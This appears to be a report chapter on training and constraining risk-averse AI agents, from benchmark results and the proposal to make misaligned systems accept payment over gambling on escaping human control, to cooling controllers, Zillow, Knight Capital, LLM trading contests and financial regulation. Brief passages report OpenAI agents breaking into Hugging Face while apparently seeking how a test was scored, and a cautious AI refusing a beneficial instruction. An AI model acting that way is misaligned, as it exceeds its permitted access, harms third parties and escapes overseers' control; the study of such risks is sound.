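On average the second gamble wins about $679,000 and the first only about $14,000, but the target agent takes the first. With an *R* of $100, the certainty equivalents are −$69,803 and −$69,849. The prizes make no visible difference to either figure, and the ranking depends only on the chance of losing everything. When stakes are this far above *R*, the target attitude is in effect Roy's safety-first rule, and a model can answer correctly by comparing 14 with 22 per cent. (A separate set of questions tests for too much caution, with a likely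 but tiny gain as the wrong answer.)

Even so, the best models failed about three times in ten at the largest stakes. If the firm's system chose plan A in 70 per cent of years and plan C in the rest, the yearly chance of ruin would be about 2.9 per cent, nearly three times a 1 per cent limit. Zhang and colleagues say the learned caution is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

A model trained to score answers instead of giving them did much better. It rated risk-averse reasoning above reasoning that was too bold or too cautious in 99.6 per cent of pairs. Judging a pair is easier than producing the right answer, but a firm might be able to use such a model to screen another system's decisions.

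### When the question changes shape

Real decisions differ from training in more than the size of their stakes. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) also varied the form of the question. Some tests put the decision inside a longer task or required the model to act through a software tool. Others replaced numerical probabilities with words such as "likely", or asked the model to divide a budget instead of choosing from a list of options.

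They compared the earlier training methods with character training, which starts from a written description of the kind of agent the model should be. One copy of the model has the description in its prompt and acts as the teacher. A second copy, without the description, answers open-ended questions about uncertain decisions, and training moves its word probabilities towards the teacher's. The training questions never used the benchmark's format of numbered options with stated probabilities.

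On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained version answered 90 and 95 per cent of the reworded risk questions correctly, against 46 to 57 per cent for models trained on the benchmark's own format. On the two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. The Qwen comparison also overstates the benefit of character training, because it uses the best of twelve descriptions and is therefore subject to the optimiser's curse.

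The failures are more useful to a designer than the averages. When questions no longer came with a menu of options, models trained on the benchmark's format often still answered in that format and put the whole budget into the gamble, because they had learned to be cautious on a particular kind of test. After character training, the larger Gemma model instead answered without calculating and was too cautious on every question where the target agent would be nearly indifferent.

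Caution about one kind of stake also didn't carry over fully to others. In the Gemma models, it transferred strongly to computing time but more weakly to lives saved and to a user's money. The result for a user's money matters most to an organisation, because an agent that is careful with its own imaginary money may be less careful with the firm's.

Character training also made all four models express a stronger preference for immediate reward. Dhoot and colleagues measured this with written questions and did not observe it in long tasks. If this preference affects behaviour, it could undo some of the benefit of caution, because an agent that gives too little weight to later years has less reason to avoid plan C. The models' general knowledge hardly changed. In the description, statements about what the agent is like worked better than instructions for particular situations, and adding worked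 examples usually made the results worse.

### Caution about the agent's own resources

Both training studies test a proposal from Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, who is also an author of both studies. They want AI systems to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power, so that a system with the wrong goals would rather accept a modest payment than gamble on escaping human control. Whether this would work is a larger question, but two parts of the argument matter for ordinary delegation: whether a cautious agent would still be useful, and whether its caution would extend to situations nobody can train on.

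An agent that avoids risk may be a poor manager, because plan A earns less than half as much as plan B and research often fails before it succeeds. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the agent need only be cautious about its own resources. Most traders are risk-averse about their own wealth, and hedge funds already use salaries and bonuses to make them bolder with the fund's money.

The arithmetic is simple for an agent with an *R* of $100. On a scale where nothing is worth 0 and unlimited wealth is worth 1, its utility from a payment *w* is

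$$u(w)=1-e^{-w/100}.$$

Payments of $10.50, $69 and $230 have utilities of about 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which are evenly spaced. If the agent receives these amounts when the firm's result is −40, 0 and 40 respectively, it will be indifferent between a sure 0 and an even chance of −40 or 40. So the agent will treat the firm's money as a risk-neutral manager would. The firm could produce any other attitude to risk by changing the pay scale.

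This only partly answers the objection. The pay scale can implement the owners' risk preference only if its designer already knows their *R*. And if the scale continues in a straight line, the payment reaches zero when the firm loses 50. The agent then receives nothing whether the firm loses 50 or 5,000, so its liability is limited again and plan D is attractive again. The firm would need a separate rule against such losses, or something else it could take from the agent.

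Payment also has to depend on the quality of the work, which is hard when nobody can yet judge it. Forethought proposes auditing some of the work closely, having another AI system criticise it, or postponing payment until people can judge it. This seems workable for a forecast that can later be checked against the outcome. It is harder for protection against a rare disaster, because years without a disaster look the same whether or not the protection was good.

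Thornley and MacAskill concede a further problem with caution about outcomes themselves. A system that cares about human welfare and is risk-averse about it might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good but slightly raise the chance of catastrophe. Payment can help if the agent could use the money to soften the catastrophe. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is *q* without the instruction, obeying would multiply it by *k*, and the agent would receive and spend its payment in a fraction *p* of catastrophes. An agent that mainly wants to avoid unsoftened catastrophes will obey if

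$$kq(1-p)<q,\qquad\text{that is, if } k<\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

With *p* at 90 per cent, it tolerates a tenfold increase in risk, but a useful instruction might multiply an original risk of one in a million by a thousand. They therefore advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with the unrestricted pursuit of welfare, and prefer systems that follow instructions within set limits.

On generalisation, they argue that risk aversion is easier to teach than most goals because a trainer can calculate the right answer to every gamble. With the exponential function, that answer doesn't depend on the agent's wealth, so the trainer doesn't need to know what other resources the agent expects to have. Training also has room for error, because an agent with an *R* of $1 million instead of $100 would still accept an affordable payment. They suggest training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes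 up to $100,000, but admit that no test can reproduce a real chance to seize power.

These advantages are weaker for a firm. Its best plan changes from A to B when *R* passes about 44, so being wrong by a factor of ten thousand is not acceptable. The firm should also become more careful as its reserve shrinks, which an agent with the exponential function will not do.

### Testing an attitude where it will be used

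A designer should therefore start from the range that the measurements support and check whether the decision changes within it. The decision stays the same across the range for the directors whose answers gave 60 and 104, so the system only needs to behave like an agent somewhere in that range.

A mistake in units is larger than any disagreement between methods of measurement. If the firm counts in thousands of dollars, an *R* of 60 means $60,000, which is 600 times the $100 tolerance that Zhang and colleagues trained. With an *R* of $100, plan A would have a certainty equivalent of −$496,000, and a system that had learned the benchmark's attitude perfectly would suspend the business rather than run the firm's safest plan.

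The tests should involve the firm's money, in the amounts it really decides about, and use the documents and software that the system will work with. They should include risks that the system ought to accept, since a model that refuses everything would pass a test of caution alone. Choices near the edges of the board's range show whether the system has learned a specific degree of caution or only a general reluctance to take risks. By the 3/*n* rule, the firm needs about 300 trials without a ruinous choice to put an upper limit of 1 per cent on the rate of such choices, and it has to repeat the trials when the vendor changes the model.

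When the options are few and clear, a more dependable approach is for the system to estimate the possible results of each plan and for a conventional program to apply the limit on ruin and calculate the certainty equivalents. The board can then read and change *R*, as Paté-Cornell asks, and the model's own attitude to risk matters less. That attitude can still affect the estimates and the many small decisions that never go through the program.

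## Deployed systems and the limits placed on them

A program that limits a learned system can check the system's actions exactly, such as the size of an order or the setting of a pump, but it can only predict their results, such as a loss or a room temperature. In the deployments on record, it mattered a lot whether the limit applied to actions or results and whether software enforced it.

### Cooling within operators' bounds

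*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google gave a learned controller direct control of cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how different settings would affect energy use and temperature. The controller picks the settings with the lowest predicted energy use among those that meet the safety constraints.

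Operators at Google's data centres wrote the constraints on the controller. The controller first discards any settings it is unsure about. Software checks the settings it chooses against the operators' list, and the local control system then checks them against its own constraints. If the controller breaks a constraint or an operator switches it off, the plant returns to its older rule-based control. Google also gave up some savings for reliability by keeping the controller within a narrower range than it might have allowed.

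Gamble and Gao report that savings rose from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later. These figures come from the company that built the controller. They are measured against the data centres' own past performance, so the reported savings include the effect of any other improvement in that period. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source establishes that it is more than predictive control.

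*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a later trial that had a comparison group. A similar controller ran at a university and in a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic, alternating daily with the existing rule-based controller so that both faced similar weather. The new controller saved about 9 per cent of energy at one site and 13 per cent at the other. These lower figures don't show that Google's were inflated, because the buildings differ too much from data centres.

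The controller in that trial chose 12 settings at a time and had to respect 24 constraints on sensor readings. Several networks predicted each reading. If μ is their average prediction, σ is the spread between them and *u* is the limit, the controller kept an action only if

$$\mu+\alpha\sigma\le u,$$

where α sets the margin for doubt. Suppose that water may not exceed 8 °C and the networks predict 7.6 °C with a spread of 0.3. The action passes if α is 1 and fails if α is 2. As data accumulate and the networks agree more closely, the controller can move nearer to the limit, as it should when its caution comes from doubt about an estimate.

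Luo and colleagues chose this design after trying other ways to write the limits. They found it very hard to get specific penalties for breaking a limit, much as a board finds it hard to state *R*, and they could not guarantee that future readings would obey a hard limit. Readings therefore stay within their limits only if the controller's predictions are right, although it can always keep its own settings within limits. In cooling, a small breach usually means a warm room, and the next day's training includes the error, but a ruined organisation cannot learn from its error in this way.

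### One forecast error in thousands of homes

In 2018 Zillow, an American property website, launched Zillow Offers, a programme that bought homes directly from their owners, repaired them and resold them. Zillow based its offers partly on its own price forecasts, and it had to wait months to learn whether those forecasts were right. It hoped to roughly break even on the homes and earn money from related services such as mortgages.

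On 2 November 2021, Zillow announced that it would close the programme. It reported buying 9,680 homes in the third quarter, more than twice as many as in the second. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to get back. It forecast a further loss of $240 million to $265 million and planned to cut about a quarter of its staff. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

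Buying more homes averages out some forecasting errors but not others. Suppose each forecast has an error of its own, with standard deviation σ, and all forecasts share another error, with standard deviation τ, because they come from one model of one market. For *n* homes, the standard deviation of the total error is

$$\sqrt{n\sigma^2+n^2\tau^2}.$$

With σ at $30,000 and τ at $10,000, the total for 10,000 homes is about $100 million. Without the shared error it would be $3 million. The shared error is the smaller of the two, but it causes nearly all the risk once the programme is large.

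Owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high, so a company that buys homes based on price forecasts will tend to buy the ones it has overvalued, as in the optimiser's curse.

Zillow held about 9,800 homes at the end of the quarter, so the write-down averaged roughly $31,000 a home. With 3,000 homes, the same average error would have cost about $93 million. A cap on the number of homes can be set without forecasting their prices, so it would have limited the loss even though nobody knew in advance how wrong the model was.

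The case does not show that the model alone caused the programme's failure. When Zillow paused new purchases in October 2021, it blamed a backlog in renovations. A shareholder lawsuit later alleged that the company had deliberately raised offers above the model's prices to buy more homes. The closest comparison is Opendoor, a rival that kept buying after Zillow stopped and lost about $1.4 billion in 2022 when the housing market turned. That suggests the business was dangerous regardless of whose forecasts it used. Zillow survived because its managers closed the programme while the company could still afford to.

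### A position limit that blocked nothing

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had no time for such a decision on 1 August 2012, when ordinary software caused it to lose money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the sequence of events in an order of October 2013.

Knight had written new code for a trading programme that was due to start that morning. A technician failed to copy the code to one of eight servers. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on an old function, and on the eighth server the flag switched that function on again. The old function was meant to split a customer's order into smaller ones and stop once the order was filled. Years earlier, Knight had moved the part of the program that counted the filled shares, so the function kept sending orders after the customer's order was filled.

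In about 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders to the market. Knight bought a net $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold a net $3.15 billion of others. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, but this started the old function on those servers too. Knight lost over $460 million and needed a rescue investment of $400 million within days. It merged with a competitor, Getco, the following year.

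Knight's positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected that limit to any software that could block orders. The final positions were over 3,000 times the limit. The system had also sent 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, and nobody acted on them.

Several failures combined, so it is unclear from the SEC's account how much each one contributed. But a hard limit that rejected orders would have contained the loss whichever failure came first, so such limits are useful against faults that nobody has foreseen. It is harder to find out how often they succeed, because a broker whose software blocks a faulty program after a few orders has no reason to publish the event. The public record therefore consists mainly of failures.

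### Language models trading real money

Since 2025, several companies have let language models trade in public. The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes giving six models $10,000 each to trade contracts on six cryptocurrencies without human intervention. The only objective was to maximise profit. Nof1 also showed each model its Sharpe ratio, which compares return with volatility, hoping to discourage reckless bets. The models chose the size of each position and could use leverage, so a position could be worth several times the money behind it.

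In one published example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an account of about $10,300 and bought $67,000 of bitcoin. Together with an earlier purchase of another coin, this brought its positions to 7.7 times the value of the account. A 13 per cent fall in both coins would have wiped out the account unless an order to sell at a preset price took effect first. The bitcoin trade made a profit of about $1,800 before fees.

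The contest ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Published results differ. The table compares the balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* with those implied by the losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*.

| Model | Final balance, ForkLog | Final balance, Protos |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | in profit |
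| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | in profit |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,919 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,329 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | $5,469 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,733 |

According to ForkLog's figures, the six accounts together lost 30 per cent. The blog post *Zero alpha* (2025) records that the two winners, Qwen and DeepSeek, had more than doubled their money by 27 October. Qwen therefore lost at least 39 per cent from its peak and DeepSeek at least 48 per cent, in about a week.

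Nof1 later ran four more contests with US technology stocks. Eight models received $10,000 for each contest and traded for two weeks. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that the models lost about a third of the capital overall and that 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20 had the best result with 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 in the same contest under the same prompt.

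*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer test with stricter limits. From 12 January to 9 March 2026, six models each traded with $10,000 on Kalshi, an exchange for contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. The researchers told the models to maximise profit but did not let them borrow. Software also stopped each model from putting more than 15 per cent of its account into one market.

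| Model | Trades | Return | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% | 16.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 424 | −20.0% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% | 18.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −30.5% | 30.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −30.8% | 30.8% |

No account was ruined. The 15 per cent cap may have helped, but no model traded without it, so the test cannot show how much. Such a cap does not prevent ruin on its own, because positions in seven markets at 15 per cent each would use up a whole account, and they could all lose together if they depended on the same event.

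Trading costs may explain part of the losses. Zhang and colleagues note that buying and selling prices on these exchanges often differ by 2 to 5 cents. A model that buys at 50 cents and could sell at only 48 immediately loses 4 per cent. The same six models lost an average of only 1.1 per cent in a month on a second exchange, Polymarket, where they could search for their own markets, though one of them never traded. The researchers cannot tell whether the models chose better there or found more favourable prices.

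### How little a few weeks can show

Let *S* be a trader's Sharpe ratio, calculated from yearly returns. After *T* years, the trader's average return above that of a safe asset will be about

$$S\sqrt{T}$$

standard errors above zero. Two standard errors is a common threshold for ruling out luck, and reaching it takes 4/*S*² years. A trader with a ratio of 1, which is very good, would need four years. The first Alpha Arena lasted 16 days, after which the same trader would be only 0.2 standard errors above zero.

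*Zero alpha* tested for luck by simulating random trades with similar leverage. About one random trader in ten did as well as the best model had done by the middle of the contest. Among six such traders, there was a 47 per cent chance that at least one would match that result. The same effect appears across contests. According to Business Standard, a blog that followed 11 contests found a profitable model in every one, but the median model made a profit in only two. Jim Moran, who writes the blog, thinks most such experiments are too short and noisy to support firm conclusions, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026).

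Rankings are just as unstable. In *Prediction Arena*, Grok 4.20 led after 34 days with a loss of 4.4 per cent, but had lost 20 per cent by the end. The results are better evidence of how the models behave than of how they rank, since very frequent trading, such as 1,418 trades in two weeks, shows up quickly and costs money in any market.

A live contest also cannot be repeated, so Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, replayed three past periods of the US stock market many times. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the gap between the best and worst of six models in the 2026 period was only 8.7 points. In 91 runs, no model showed a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles would explain.

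Replays can be unreliable too, because information from the future can leak into them. Wang tested a simple rule that buys after good company news and sells after bad. When the test matched news to prices by date, the rule appeared to earn 0.32 per cent a trade, because the test treated news published in the evening as known at that day's close. With the true publication times, the rule lost 0.07 per cent a trade. Models may also have memorised the period. Given no data, GPT-5.6 Luna guessed how stocks had moved in 2022, and its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves.

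Much of the research on trading agents leaves basic details of testing unclear. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, surveyed 185 studies, of which 80 tested a system that acted in a real or simulated market. Only 50 of the 80 reported a chronological split of the data, and only 47 reported explicit trading costs. A strategy that trades often can look profitable only because the test leaves out these costs.

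### Customers' settings and limits outside the model

Thousands of people have already funded trading agents and set the limits themselves. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two services that their company runs. In the first, customers gave real cryptocurrency to 3,505 agents, which traded 12 novelty coins for 21 days in February and March 2026. The median account kept about half its value, and 16 per cent of accounts made a profit. Each trade had a 2.3 per cent fee, so an account that traded its whole balance thirty times would have lost about half of it to fees alone.

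The second service began in June 2026 and mostly uses imaginary money at live prices. Customers choose a risk level from 1 to 5, and each step up adds about 0.4 to the leverage an agent uses. This resembles the adjustable risk attitude that Paté-Cornell wants, but it doesn't represent a risk preference. Suppose an owner with exponential utility buys *x* units of something with an expected gain of μ and a standard deviation of σ per unit. The certainty equivalent is

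$$x\mu-\frac{x^2\sigma^2}{2R},$$

which is highest when *x* = *R*μ/σ². The owner should therefore hold much less of a volatile coin than of a calm one with the same expected gain. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 positions into six groups by market volatility. The most volatile group was 5.7 times as volatile as the calmest, so by the formula its positions should have been about 32 times smaller. In fact the median leverage was 5 in every group, and positions were somewhat larger in the volatile ones.

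When losses nearly use up the money behind a position, the exchange closes it by force. This happened to 0.7 per cent of positions in the least volatile group and 4.3 per cent in the most volatile. Of the 205 forced closures, 62 per cent came from one combination of settings, used in about 11 per cent of positions. Customers chose their own settings, so this does not prove that the settings caused the closures, but an operator can use the figures to see where a limit is most needed.

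Requiring the agents to state how far the price could move before a forced closure did not help. Under the prompt with this requirement, they stated the distance in 45 per cent of purchases but took positions of the same size. The exchange forcibly closed 5.8 per cent of those positions, compared with 1.2 per cent of the rest, perhaps because agents mentioned the distance mainly when they were planning a bold trade. Barton and colleagues conclude that the software that handles orders should enforce the limit.

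A prompt can still work when it states an action instead of a consideration. In Wang's replays, a rule to hold 30 per cent cash in uncertain markets reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's share in stocks by an average of 30.3 percentage points, and the share fell in all six comparisons. But one instruction can override another. In the first of the two services, the customer's settings overrode written strategy, while in the second, written strategy often overrode the setting for how frequently to trade. A customer who treats a setting as a firm limit needs to know whether written strategy can override it.

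Barton and colleagues also compared the second service with human traders on the same exchange. In one week, 15 per cent of the agents' accounts made money, compared with 53 per cent of the humans' accounts. The humans came from a leaderboard, which may over-represent successful traders. But the agents' simulated accounts paid nothing for moving the price and were forced to close later than real ones would have been, both of which improved the agents' results.

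Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, tested whether a separate program could improve trading results without changing the forecasts. They replayed fewer than sixty past decisions on Polymarket. Staking 10 dollars on every forecast that looked profitable lost 10.7 per cent. Staking more where the apparent edge was larger lost 55.5 per cent, because the largest apparent edges were often the largest forecasting errors. A program that rejected doubtful trades and capped exposure still lost 4.7 per cent. When it also limited stakes to a quarter of the Kelly amount, it made 15.9 per cent, or 131 dollars, which is too small a profit to prove much.

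A stricter design prevents the language model from inventing an objective. *Dynamic Objective Selection with Safeguards and LLM Oversight for Financial Decision-Making* (ICLR 2026) uses a conventional classifier to propose an objective from a short list, such as seeking returns or avoiding losses, based on recent returns. The language model can only accept the proposal or replace it with a safe default chosen in advance. Fixed rules force the default when confidence is low, and other controls limit how often the objective can change.

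At worst, the language model can then approve a poor proposal or choose the default needlessly. People still have to write the list and the default. Recent returns are also weak evidence of the owners' *R*. If the objectives on the list imply different values of *R*, the classifier changes the owners' risk preference whenever it changes the objective. The firm could avoid this by keeping *R* fixed and using the classifier to update its estimates of each plan's mean and standard deviation.

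### Limits set by regulators

An organisation has little reason to limit losses that fall on others. During a test, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Their apparent pursuit of a score harmed a third party. Regulators limit such losses in some industries, but they do not always state how much risk is too much.

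| Rule | Applies to | What it fixes | What it leaves to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvency II | Insurers in the EU | Enough capital to survive a year with 99.5% probability | Which risks to take and, with approval, the model that measures them |
| Basel market-risk standard | Banks' trading | Capital based on the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases | Which positions to take and, with approval, the model |
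| Rule 15c3-5 | US brokers with access to exchanges | Automatic checks before an order reaches the market | The size of every threshold |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A continuous process of finding, reducing and testing risks | Which remaining risk is acceptable |

Solvency II contains a chance constraint with a one-year horizon. A firm that exactly met the standard every year for twenty years would still have a 9.5 per cent chance of failing at least once. The Basel standard uses expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, over ten days or more and with data from a time of stress. The table below applies both measures to one year of the example firm's plans. The last row is a safer version of plan D, which sells catastrophe cover, with the chance of losing 5,000 reduced from 0.9 to 0.4 per cent.

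| Plan | Reserve needed for 99.5% survival | Reserve needed for the average of the worst 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 21.8 | 19.4 |
| B | 54.4 | 48.4 |
| C | 113.8 | 101.9 |
| Safer plan D | 0 | 750 |

With a reserve of 50, the firm could follow plan B under Basel's number but not under Solvency II's. Solvency II is stricter for the bell-shaped plans, but it requires no reserve for the safer plan D, because the disaster is rarer than one year in 200. Under Basel's number, plan D would need a reserve far larger than the firm has. Neither number helps if the model's estimate of the chance of disaster is wrong, which is why supervisors have to approve insurers' and banks' own models.

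Solvency II also specifies what happens when an insurer misses the standard, which a constraint alone does not. The insurer has two months to submit a recovery plan and normally six months to restore its capital. If its capital falls below a second, lower requirement, it has one month to submit a plan and three months to carry it out, and it can lose its licence if it fails. The supervisor therefore intervenes before the insurer runs out of capital. The standard exists to protect policyholders, so a board that wants its firm to last may reasonably choose a stricter one.

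The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010, takes the opposite approach. A broker must have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital thresholds, as well as orders that look mistaken in price or size. The broker sets the thresholds, which only have to be appropriate and reasonably designed. The rule was in force when Knight failed, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under it. Knight's $2 million ceiling might have satisfied a regulator, but Knight breached the rule because no software enforced the ceiling.

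Article 9 of the EU AI Act leaves still more to judgement. The provider of a high-risk system must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must also test the system against thresholds defined in advance, but the Act does not set those thresholds. The risks covered do not include the financial ruin of the organisation that uses the system.

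These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *The National Law Review*. The high-risk list includes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, but not an agent that trades a lender's own money.
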